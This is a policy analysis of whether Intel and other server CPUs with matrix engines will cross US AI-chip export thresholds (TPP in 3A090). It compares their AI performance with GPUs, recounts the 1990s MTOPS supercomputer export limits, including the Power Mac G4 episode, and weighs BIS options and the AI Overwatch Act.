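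Faster matrix engines would add very little while a model is writing its answer. The AMX code in *HiNa-MoE* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used up to 96 percent of the measured memory bandwidth of a 32-core Xeon from 2023. Each layer took about the same time whether each expert processed 1 token or 16, because nearly all of that time was spent fetching weights. On one mixture-of-experts model, the CPUs were competitive with a workstation GPU at small and moderate batch sizes, but the GPU was faster at larger ones.

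The team works at China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university that BIS placed on its list of restricted buyers in 2015. BIS worries most about users like this, but at its base clock of 2.1 GHz, the Xeon has a TPP of about 1,100, which is below every threshold in 3A090.

### A standard benchmark

MLPerf Inference is an industry benchmark in which companies run the same models under fixed rules. Lenovo Press reports version 6.0 results for a server with two 86-core Intel Xeon 6787P CPUs running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights. It produced 776 tokens per second when it could process requests in any order, and 282 when it had to respond within a time limit. According to Intel, no other server CPU maker submits results for CPUs working alone, so the benchmark offers no comparison with AMD's or Arm's chips.

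In 2026, SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reported 4,021 tokens per second from a single B200, a recent Nvidia data-centre GPU, running a model that uses about 32 billion of its roughly one trillion weights per token. Measured by weights used per second, the GPU did about 20 times as much work as the two Xeons, though its TPP is only about six times theirs if theirs is calculated at base clock.

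The ratio is only approximate because the tests differ in many ways. For example, the GPU test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and 4-bit numbers. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a unit of TPP delivers less on a CPU than on an AI chip, even with large batches, where TPP should be a fair measure.

### Cost and power

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2025) has the most careful cost comparison. The team ran Llama 2 7B on a 60-core Xeon with AMX and on an H100, both in a secure mode that shields data from the cloud operator. The secure mode slowed each chip by less than about 10 percent in most tests, so it probably doesn't affect the comparison much.

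At small batch sizes, a million tokens cost up to twice as much on the GPU as on the CPU. The CPU's cost advantage shrank as the batch grew and was gone at a batch size of 128. With longer prompts, it disappeared at smaller batch sizes. At a batch size of 4, doubling the prompt length turned an 86 percent advantage for the CPU into a 10 percent disadvantage.

The choice of model favoured the CPU, since a model with 7 billion weights leaves most of an H100 unused. Intel also provided hardware and funding for the work. The result depends on rental prices too, because the team used Google's spot prices (discounted rates for spare capacity) and a customer can rent part of a CPU. In the team's tests, speed stopped rising at about 32 cores because memory became the limit, so a customer who rented all 60 would pay for much more TPP and get almost no extra speed.

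Purchase prices, however, favor the GPU. Chrapek and colleagues list the Xeon at $10,710 and the H100 at about $30,000. The Xeon has about 358 GB/s of bandwidth and the H100 version they used has about 3,900 GB/s, so the GPU offers nearly four times as much bandwidth per dollar, and its price includes memory. Vera is also expensive. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia begins Vera CPU sales pitch to Chinese clients* (2026), expects a single chip to cost well over $20,000 before bulk discounts.

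Memory capacity costs less on a CPU than on an AI chip. Wang and colleagues put ordinary server memory at about $3 per gigabyte and HBM at about $30. Memory prices can change quickly, but a tenfold gap explains why someone with a 700-gigabyte model and few users would consider a CPU.

Going by the chips' specifications, the GPU is more power-efficient. The H200 has a power limit of 700 watts, and the Xeon 6980P has a limit of 500. Per kilowatt, the H200 can read the 70-gigabyte model about 98 times a second, compared with about 24 for the Xeon. For arithmetic, the H200 has about 22.6 TPP per watt, compared with about 8.9 for the Xeon. These figures slightly overstate the GPU's advantage because they leave out the power used by the CPU it needs to run the server.

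### Training

A high TPP should help a CPU most in training, which is mostly arithmetic on large batches, but it still doesn't help enough. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of training text, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, which is typical for a well-run project, 1,000 H100s would finish the job in 17 days. At the 40 trillion operations per second that Kim and colleagues measured, it would take 10,000 CPUs to finish in the same time. At 500 watts each, the CPUs would draw 5 megawatts, compared with 0.7 for the GPUs. This comparison favors the CPUs, because their rate comes from a test of matrix multiplication alone, while the GPUs' rate is for a whole training run.

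It also leaves out communication between chips. The chips in a training run have to combine their results after every step, which is harder with ten times as many chips. An H100 can exchange data with the other GPUs in its server at 900 GB/s. CPUs depend on slower links. For example, NVIDIA connects the Vera CPUs in its new racks with InfiniBand, a network whose latest ports carry 100 GB/s each. A government with no other source of chips could train a mid-sized model this way, but it would be expensive.

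### Can CPUs free GPUs for other work?

The better argument for controlling fast CPUs is that they could stretch a limited supply of GPUs. A Chinese company could move small inference jobs to CPUs it already owns and keep its GPUs for training. By the H100 comparison above, three to seven of the 2023 Xeons could replace one H100 on work limited by memory. But cloud companies usually batch their requests, which shifts the limit towards arithmetic, so replacing an H100 would take many more Xeons.

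CPUs can also share a job with a GPU. When a GPU serves many long conversations, their key-value caches fill its memory and new users have to wait. Lin and colleagues let the CPU take over some conversations and continue them independently, using AMX for the matrix work. In tests with long answers, this raised throughput by 11.5 to 90.6 percent over vLLM, a widely used program for serving models on GPUs.

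Kim and colleagues report larger gains for models that don't fit in a single H100. Throughput was up to 5.1 times that of the best existing software for such setups when a newer Xeon shared the computation, and up to 3.7 times with the 2023 Xeon. Faster matrix engines evidently help here, which gives the argument some support.

But the thresholds would miss many of the CPUs that can do this. One of the machines Lin and colleagues used had a 12-core Xeon with a TPP of about 470 at its base clock. Controlling the 6980P would deny buyers the best chips for this work, but they could still use several smaller ones.

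### Running agents

CPUs may matter most to AI for running the tools that AI agents use, which involves no matrix arithmetic. The agent's model generates a step, the CPU carries it out, and the model uses the result to generate the next step.

The CPU can account for most of a task's time. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) reports that tool processing took up to 88 percent of the total time in workloads that relied heavily on tools. In that extreme case, doubling the speed of the GPU would shorten the task by at most 6 percent, while doubling the speed of the tools would shorten it by 44 percent. Better GPUs increase the CPU's share, as *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) also notes, because the model finishes sooner while the CPU's work takes just as long.

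Demand for server CPUs has exceeded supply. Reuters reported that Intel warned Chinese customers in early 2026 that deliveries could take up to six months, and that AMD called the global market tight. Nvidia expected its Vera CPU to bring in $20 billion in revenue in its current financial year.

TPP barely affects this part of a CPU's value. A compiler runs just as fast on a CPU with a TPP of 500 as on an otherwise identical one with a TPP of 5,000. A Chinese company that wants CPUs for its agents can therefore buy chips without matrix engines, such as Vera, and lose nothing.

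## How did ordinary processors overtake the supercomputer limits of the 1990s?

Ordinary processors overtook the limits because chip makers released faster products every few months, while the government could take years to raise a limit. From January 1996, the United States required a licence to sell a civilian buyer in China a computer rated above 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). By 2004, most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report written for Congress. The government had raised the limit five times by then, and in 2006 it replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

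### From a list of machines to a number

In 1984, the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to control their export jointly. At first they used a list of the ten or so fastest machines (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995). In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold, treating any computer above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer.

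Like total processing performance (TPP), MTOPS was a theoretical peak that an exporter calculated from a machine's specifications, and it gave more credit for operations on longer numbers. A 32-bit operation counted for two-thirds of a 64-bit one. Unlike TPP, MTOPS included a small discount for machines with several processors. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, gives manufacturers' figures of 1,283 MTOPS for one 550-megahertz Pentium III Xeon and 8,983 MTOPS, seven times as much, for a server with eight of them.

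The 195 MTOPS limit lasted less than three years. In February 1993, an employee of Silicon Graphics challenged President Clinton to lift it because the company's workstations now exceeded it. In September, HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) reported that the administration would redefine a supercomputer as a machine of 2,000 MTOPS or more. Japan would agree only to 1,500, which took effect in February 1994. In January 1996, the United States raised the threshold to 2,000 and sorted countries into four tiers.

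| Tier | Countries | Licence required from January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan and other close allies | none |
| 2 | most of Latin America, Africa and Asia, and parts of Eastern Europe | above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel | above 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya and a few others | almost all exports prohibited |

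### The test behind the 7,000 limit

Officials based the new limits partly on the study by Goodman and colleagues, which the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned from Stanford University. Goodman and colleagues proposed a test for whether any limit can work.

An export limit has to lie between two levels of performance. The lower level is that of the fastest computer that governments can't realistically keep from a determined buyer, because it is on sale everywhere or because the buyer's own country makes something as good. The upper level is that of the slowest computer that can do the military work the government wants to prevent. A limit below the lower level creates paperwork for exporters without stopping buyers, while a limit above the upper level lets through some computers that can do the military work. Once the lower level has risen past the upper one, no limit can avoid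 both problems.

To find the lower level, Goodman and colleagues looked at what makes a computer hard to track: small size, a low entry price, sales through dealers, thousands of units in the field, and an owner who can add processors without the maker's help. They judged that a system becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, when a second-hand market has developed. The fastest machines that fit this description in mid-1995 were large servers such as the Silicon Graphics Challenge, which a buyer could order in a small configuration below the limit and expand later. These machines put the lower level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS.

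To find the upper level, they asked people who did military computing for the least powerful machine that would meet their needs. One group of research and development uses needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, which needed at least about 10,000, included battlefield surveillance, defence against anti-ship missiles and weather forecasts precise enough for military operations. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore passed the test in 1995.

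But the computing power that a given task needs stays the same, or falls as programmers improve the software, while the fastest uncontrollable computer keeps getting faster. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, for example, and by 1999 a desktop computer could have more than twice that. Goodman and colleagues expected the fastest uncontrollable computer to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. By that forecast, the government would be unable to control computers fast enough for the uses at 7,000 MTOPS within about two years, and for those at 10,000 before 2000. A gap between the two levels could remain only if new military uses needed much faster machines.

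Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in their 1998 report, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They found many military uses, but few that were extremely important, within the abilities of a country of concern, and dependent on a computer that the government could still control.

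The administration followed the test only in part. Its civilian limit of 7,000 matched the first group of military uses. Its limit of 2,000 for military buyers was less than half of what the study considered controllable, and officials could neither explain nor document how they had chosen it, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). The study had also recommended a review at least every 12 months, but the next increase came three and a half years later.

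### The 1998 defence act

By that time Congress had made the limits harder to change. After the 1996 reform, exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. A Sun Microsystems computer ended up at a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army. Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997.

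Under the act, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, even to a civilian. If the department of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The government also had to check on each of these computers after delivery.

The President could raise the 2,000 level, but only six months after sending Congress a report. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, every significant military use of computers up to the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security.

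At a U.S. House hearing in late 1999, a member of Congress who defended the act said it had not shut down supercomputer exports, and GAO's figures support this. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 computers above 2,000 MTOPS for Tier 3 countries, 1,924 of them for China. Only 141, or 3.4 percent, needed a licence because of a possible military or otherwise sensitive use. A company selling a few hundred large servers could tolerate a form and a ten-day wait, but the act caused more trouble when a desktop computer passed 2,000 MTOPS.

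### The Power Mac G4

Apple began selling the Power Mac G4 in the autumn of 1999. GAO lists its 400-megahertz processor at 2,469 MTOPS. Intel's 733-megahertz Pentium III was rated at only 1,710. The G4's rating per megahertz was 2.6 times the Pentium's, mostly because its new vector unit could do four 32-bit multiplications and four additions in every cycle.

The administration had already decided that 2,000 MTOPS was too low. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's (BIS from 2002) *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), computers up to 6,500 MTOPS were too widely available to control. The revision raised the civilian licence limit from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS on 3 August 1999. The notice level and the military limit had to wait until the six months ended, and rose from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS on 23 January 2000.

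The G4 went on sale during the wait. MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) quotes an Associated Press story from that May saying that Apple couldn't market the computer in more than 50 countries until the change took effect in January. In June, Senator Harry Reid read into the Senate record a letter from an industry group, which said the late adjustment and the six-month wait had effectively kept Apple and IBM from selling single-processor personal computers in some markets.

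Both sources are from the time, so the story is basically true, but later versions exaggerate it. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* says the G4's speed of one gigaflop put it in the same category as munitions. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* says the Pentagon banned its sale. In fact, the rule came from the Commerce Department, set its limits in MTOPS rather than gigaflops, and didn't ban civilian sales of the G4. Apple could have sold one to a civilian in Moscow by submitting a form and waiting ten days, provided there was no objection. But the form required the same information as a licence application, which made the procedure useless for a product sold in shops.

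Apple wasn't the only company affected. AMD's 700-megahertz Athlon, also new in 1999, had 2,130 MTOPS.

### Five increases in under three years

The table compares the licence limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 after each increase with the ordinary hardware of the time. The limits come from McLoughlin and Fergusson. The hardware figures for 2000 and 2001 are forecasts from GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) and GAO's 1999 report.

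| Limit raised | New limit (MTOPS) | Desktop or server processor | Server with several processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | 12,300 | Pentium III, 1,710 | eight processors, 8,983 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Pentium III Xeon due by July, 1,750 | eight processors, 12,251 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | fastest mass-market chip, 3,000 to 4,000 | eight processors, due in early 2001, 26,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | chip due in late 2000, 6,100 | four processors, about 24,000 |
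| March 2002 | 190,000 | Itanium, 6,500 | 32 processors, 190,000 |

Officials based the civilian limit on the performance of multiprocessor servers, so no single processor came near the limit of its year. They chose 12,300 MTOPS in 1999 because Intel was about to release a processor that would give an eight-processor server 12,251. A year later they chose 28,000 because they expected eight-processor servers to reach 26,000. In 2002 they based the limit on a popular server with 32 Itanium processors.

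The last of these limits was more than fifteen times the first. Over that period, the processors in the server that officials considered ordinary became 3.7 times as fast, rising from 1,750 to 6,500 MTOPS each, and their number rose from eight to 32. Multiplying the two changes accounts for nearly the whole increase. Faster chips alone would have justified a limit of only about 46,000 MTOPS.

From August 2000, military and civilian buyers in Tier 3 had the same limit. In January 2001, just before leaving office, President Clinton said he supported ending the controls on computers because no meaningful standard for them existed, but he kept the controls because the 1998 act required them.

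### Clusters of uncontrolled computers

A buyer who couldn't get a fast computer could connect many slower ones into a cluster, where they split up a job and exchange results over a network. In 1995, Goodman and colleagues found that a cluster of about 16 workstations could match more tightly integrated machines on many tasks. Clusters did best on work that divides into independent parts, such as running one calculation many times with different inputs. They did worse on weather prediction, where the parts have to keep exchanging results, because cluster networks were ten to a hundred times slower than the connections inside a supercomputer. For this reason, Goodman and colleagues left clusters out when they calculated their lower level.

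Five years later, this was harder to justify. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed this finding in February 2000. The limit that took effect that August was 28,000 MTOPS. By simple addition, a buyer could reach 70,000 MTOPS with about 41 Pentium III computers of 1,710 MTOPS each. The exporter didn't have to give notice of any of them, because each was below the 2,000 MTOPS notice level.

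GAO concluded that the export control system for computers was ineffective. It published a photograph of a cluster at the Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a Tier 3 country. Another Indian facility, on the Commerce Department's list of risky buyers, advertised a design for clusters of workstations.

However, the figure of 70,000 MTOPS overstates what clusters could do. GAO itself noted that the measure is inaccurate for clusters because it ignores the network between the machines. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told the auditors that a cluster was easier to build than to run. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. A 70,000 MTOPS cluster was therefore not equal to a supercomputer with the same rating, but for work that splits into independent parts, it was good enough to make a 28,000 MTOPS limit ineffective.

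### The case against raising the limits

Critics of the increases mainly complained that exported computers were already reaching the wrong people and that nobody had worked out how much the increases would harm security.

The best-known critic was a committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox, which published its findings on China in May 1999. It found that Chinese buyers had got around the controls and were clustering slower computers, and that China resisted inspections. In the chapter *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, the committee reported that the US government had checked only once how a buyer in China was using a high-performance computer. It also described a loophole that a Defense Department study had found. A buyer could order a computer just below the 7,000 limit and later add processors that were each below 2,000, without anyone notifying the government.

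The committee wanted an annual assessment of the threat from computer exports to China, and a law requiring tests before export of how well a computer worked in a cluster. Two months after the committee published its report, the administration announced the increase to 12,300.

GAO made the second complaint in three reports. In 1998, it found that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. For instance, the study's threshold for too many computers to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. The study also hadn't assessed what countries of concern could do with faster computers, though this was part of its task. Its principal author said the government didn't collect the necessary data. The administration raised the limits in 1996 without doing its own analysis of the threat, and the number of computer export licences fell from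 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

In 1999, GAO tested the claim that eight-processor servers were too common to control. The Defense Department said manufacturers would produce millions of four- and eight-processor servers. But an industry study the department had used forecast about 550,000 four-processor and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor servers for 2000, mostly for the United States and its allies. Customers also had to go back to the vendor to add a Pentium III to an eight-processor server. Neither the President's report nor the regulations defined "widely available" or "controllable".

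The 2000 report looked at military applications. The President's justification for the 28,000 limit mentioned 22 of these, but the 1998 study it relied on, by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, listed 172 that people had run on computers up to that level, including 47 between 20,000 and 28,000.

A June 1998 Department of Energy study provided better evidence on the security risk. It concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear weapons programme more than any other, especially if a treaty banned test explosions. They would help Russia less because it already had so much test data. A country building a simple first weapon could manage with personal computers.

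GAO was right that the administration had not addressed the security side of the argument. But the administration was also right that the old limits had stopped working, and GAO eventually agreed. A thorough study of 172 military uses would have shown what the country was losing, but it would not have stopped anyone from getting 41 desktop computers.

### A new measure for computers

By 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had all called for an end to MTOPS. GAO objected that the measure depended almost entirely on clock speed and ignored how fast a computer could fetch data from memory. In a 1997 review, experts found that computers' real performance differed from their ratings by up to a factor of two.

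In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, approved a replacement called adjusted peak performance (APP). The United States adopted it in 2006. APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind that scientific simulations use. The exporter takes each processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results:

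APP = sum of (weight × peak 64-bit rate)

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A "vector processor" here means the kind found in traditional Cray supercomputers, with registers that hold at least 64 numbers each. A modern server CPU's AVX-512 registers hold eight 64-bit numbers, so its weight is 0.3. If a vector supercomputer and a cluster of ordinary processors can both do 10 trillion operations per second, the first has an APP of 9 and the second an APP of 3.

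The difference in weights is consistent with what Goodman and colleagues found in 1995. Programmers could get good performance out of a vector supercomputer on a wide range of problems, while machines with many ordinary processors often fell well short of their peak. The weights also let makers of ordinary computers export three times as much peak performance under the same limit.

A matrix engine raises a CPU's APP only if it handles 64-bit numbers, which Intel's AMX does not. At its base clock, the Xeon 6980P can do about 8.2 trillion 64-bit operations per second with its vector units, which gives it an APP of about 2.5. The H100 can do 67 trillion, about eight times as many. The H100's TPP, however, is less than four times the Xeon's. APP, the older measure for computers, therefore separates these two chips more widely than TPP, the current measure for AI chips, although APP wasn't designed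 for AI and ignores the short number formats that most AI work uses.

### From chip limits to military buyers

Processors sold on their own had a separate limit, which in 1999 was 1,900 MTOPS for civilian buyers in China and Russia. GAO noted that the other main parts of a four- or eight-processor server were largely uncontrolled. A buyer could therefore import the parts and assemble a computer that would have needed a licence if shipped whole.

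In January 2003, the government dropped this limit for general-purpose microprocessors, following a change the Wassenaar countries had made the year before. A company could now sell a processor of any speed to a civilian in China without a licence. But it needed a licence for chips above 6,500 MTOPS going to countries that the United States said supported terrorism, and also if the chip was for a military buyer or a military purpose in a country such as China or Russia. The limits on complete computers stayed in force.

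For ordinary processors, the government began to restrict exports based on who was buying the chip rather than how fast it was. This avoids a threshold that goes out of date, but it depends on the exporter knowing the customer, which is especially hard when a chip passes through two dealers. GAO had warned in 1998 that exporters to China would find it hard to tell civilian and military buyers apart without information that sometimes only the government had. The Cox committee had said much the same about Chinese private and state-owned companies.

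### How well does the precedent fit AI chips?

The G4 is the closest parallel to today's Xeons. It exceeded a limit meant for much more specialised machines because its designers had added a unit that does many small operations at once. Officials agreed that the limit was out of date but still left it in place for months while companies lost sales. Such a delay is less likely now because BIS doesn't have to wait six months before changing a TPP threshold.

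American companies dominated the supply of fast processors in the 1990s, much as Nvidia dominates AI chips today and a few foundries make nearly all the advanced ones. Nearly all the important microprocessors were American designs, and GAO found in 1998 that Tier 3 countries couldn't readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. The limits failed anyway, because the American companies sold so many fast processors through so many dealers. Unlike the 1990s rules, today's controls include the foundry presumption, which lets BIS control a chip before it reaches any dealer.

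Another difference is that China's own chips now make controls on CPUs weaker. In 1995, the fastest Chinese-built machine that Goodman and colleagues knew to be in productive use could do 400 million floating-point operations per second, well behind Western servers. Today Huawei sells a server CPU with a matrix engine in every core.

In the 1990s, supercomputers were built from ordinary processors. Cray built its T3D from the same Alpha processors that Digital Equipment Corporation put in workstations, and IBM's SP2 used the processor from its own workstations. Anyone who could buy enough workstations therefore had the main component of a supercomputer. Fast CPUs don't give a company the main component of an AI data centre, because they usually lack the high-bandwidth memory that makes AI chips useful.

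This changes the result of the Stanford test. Server CPUs fit most of its description of an uncontrollable product, since they are small and dealers sell them in large numbers. If ordinary CPUs pass a TPP of 4,800, then by that test a limit of 4,800 can no longer hold. But this conclusion would apply only to the TPP number. Nvidia's H20 has about half the TPP of the Xeon 6980P but generates text far faster, so no TPP limit can allow the Xeon and stop the H20. The 1990s limits failed because ordinary computers could do much of the work that the government wanted to prevent, whereas a TPP limit could fail while CPUs still can't do most of the work it is meant to prevent.

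The systems are also much larger now. A buyer could exceed the supercomputer limit of 2000 with 41 desktop computers, an order no exporter would have found odd. To match a large group of H100s in training, a buyer would need about ten times as many server CPUs, which are hard to order or house unnoticed. The data-centre rule of November 2026 also adds up the controlled chips in a networked system, which the limits on individual computers never did. But an order for a single server that can run a very large model for an office is as easy to overlook as the order for 41 desktops was.

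## Will regulators raise the thresholds or leave them where they are?

BIS will probably leave the thresholds where they are. It hasn't raised any performance threshold in 3A090 since the controls began in October 2022, and its one large revision made the controls stricter. Congress is also close to passing a law that could fix today's thresholds until late 2028 or 2029, by which time Intel's flagship should be well above the 4,800 threshold. If the thresholds don't change, Intel's easiest response is to sell Chinese customers server CPUs with the matrix engines turned off.

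### The record since October 2022

The first version of 3A090 covered only chips that had a total processing performance (TPP, a name BIS adopted later) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, its best data-centre GPU of 2020, barely met both conditions. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same TPP but slower links, so the entry didn't cover it.

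A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the entry and dropped the interconnect condition, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added thresholds of 1,600 and 2,400, which apply together with performance density. Since then it has changed many of the surrounding rules but kept these thresholds the same.

| Date | Main change | TPP thresholds in 3A090 |
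|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | first controls | 4,800, only for chips with fast links |
| October 2023 | no interconnect condition; density added | 4,800 alone; 1,600 and 2,400 with density |
| December 2024 | HBM added to the entry | unchanged |
| January 2025 | foundry presumption | unchanged |
| January 2026 | easier licensing policy for some chips | unchanged |
| November 2026 | data-centre limit; five more countries | unchanged |

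The January 2026 rule change is the best guide to how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might ease the effect of its chip controls on CPUs. The government wanted to allow some exports of Nvidia H200s to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, rather than raising the threshold above the H200. Exporters still have to apply for licenses, and BIS can go back to refusing them without redefining which chips it controls.

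BIS has said little about when it would revise the thresholds. In its replies to comments on the 2022 rule, it said that it had worked with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, on new parameters for 3A090. It also said that it encourages these committees and its own staff to take a "fresh look" at controls regularly, but it gave no date for a review and no test for deciding when a threshold is out of date. Between 1999 and 2002, by contrast, the government raised its computer limit five times.

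Meanwhile, the chips on both sides of the line have moved.

| Chip | Year | TPP | Percentage of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 104 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 330 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 750 |
| Intel Xeon 8480+, base clock | 2023 | 1,835 | 38 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P, base clock | 2024 | 4,194 | 87 |
| Intel Diamond Rapids, 256 cores at 2 GHz | planned for 2027 | 8,389 | 175 |

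### The case for a higher limit

BIS set the threshold at 4,800, just below the score of the best AI chip of 2020. If it soon covers CPUs built for databases and web servers, it will no longer single out unusual chips. Exporting a CPU above the threshold means paperwork for the exporter and a delay for the customer, who may be a bank or a hospital with no interest in AI.

Commenters on the 2022 rule made a more general version of this argument. Some complained that companies unsure of the rules would hold back legitimate exports. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American products the rule blocked. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that only the United States imposes, but it kept the 4,800 threshold.

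CSET applied the argument to CPUs. It expected that controls on even the fastest models would make Chinese companies fear losing access to a wider range of American processors, which would send money to Chinese designers. Over time, it warned, the United States could lose leverage and American CPU makers could lose their competitive edge. CSET was considering an exemption for CPUs rather than a higher threshold, but a higher threshold would address the same concerns.

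The chip companies' lobbying in 2026 has been about new legislation. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September the two companies asked the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the annual defence bill. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) also argued for leaving them out, because he thought they would harm the American AI chip industry. The fight is mainly over Nvidia's best GPUs, but AMD has a second reason to care, because the same thresholds will apply to its 2028 server CPUs if it gives every core a full matrix engine.

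BIS could raise the 4,800 TPP threshold and still control the AI chips it worries about most. Suppose it changed 4,800 to 12,000 throughout 3A090 and nothing else. The H100 would still exceed the limit. The A100 would fall below it but stay in the strict tier, because its performance density is 6.04 and 5.92 is enough to put a data-centre chip there. A 256-core Diamond Rapids running at 2.5 GHz, with a TPP of 10,486, would drop to the lighter tier if it had more than 1,771 square millimetres of silicon; today's 6980P has an estimated 2,276. The exporter might then be able to ship the Diamond Rapids chip after notifying BIS. To take the chip out of both tiers, BIS would have to raise the lower thresholds as well.

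But an AI chip designer could use the same opening. A chip with a TPP of 11,900, three-quarters of the H100's, would also fall in the lighter tier if its maker spread it over 2,011 square millimetres. That takes about two and a half times as much silicon as an H100, though some of it could be cheap circuitry made on an older process. Nvidia designed the A800 and the H20 around earlier versions of the rule, so BIS has to assume someone would try. The exemption for chips that aren't for data centres also uses the 4,800 figure. Raising it there would exempt fast gaming GPUs such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,285.

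### The case for leaving them alone

The release of a faster chip doesn't make older ones harmless, because the computation needed to train a given model stays the same. A buyer who wants the theoretical throughput of 10,000 H100s can get it from about 33,000 chips with a TPP just under 4,800. If the limit were 12,000, about 13,200 chips would be enough, and the buyer would need far fewer cables and buildings.

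A fixed limit also leaves buyers further behind every year. It takes 7.5 chips at the limit to match one B200 on paper. If the best AI chips double in TPP again and the limit doesn't change, it will take 15 to match one of them. For people who want to preserve an American lead, that widening gap is the purpose of the policy, and raising the limit as chips improve would defeat it.

Groups that want stricter controls take roughly this view. FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, calls the American lead in advanced AI chips critical to national security in its endorsement of the bill, *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes AI chips as "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman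 Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*.

Carson's description fits a B200 much better than a Xeon. A server CPU is an ordinary export, and the gap that matters for AI chips matters little for a processor used to run databases. Some evidence points the other way. CSET found that the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud was advertising Intel's fifth-generation Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and that the South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for certain AI applications. But the 64-core Xeon of that generation has a TPP of about 2,000 at its base clock, so holding the limit at 4,800 would not stop anyone from using it this way.

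The arguments for keeping the threshold where it is are therefore strong for AI chips but weak for CPUs. As long as one threshold covers both, BIS has good reason to base its decision on AI chips. An official who raised it would also have to explain why China should get faster chips to a Congress that is moving toward tighter controls.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act as H.R. 6875 on 18 December 2025. Its main purpose is to give Congress a say over exports of AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it has over large arms sales. The act defines those chips using numbers taken from BIS.

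In the Senate version before the U.S. Congress, S. 4456, a chip is covered if it has "1 or more digital processing units" and meets any one of these tests:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more
- at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth, at least 1,100 of interconnect bandwidth, or at least 1,700 for the two combined

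A CPU could meet this definition because its cores are digital processing units. A chip has to meet only one of the tests, so a CPU with a TPP of 5,000 would be covered even if its memory were slow. The first three tests have the same outer boundary as 3A090 but no lighter tier, so the Xeon 6980P, which is in 3A090's lighter tier today at its advertised base clock, would be a covered chip, as a B200 would.

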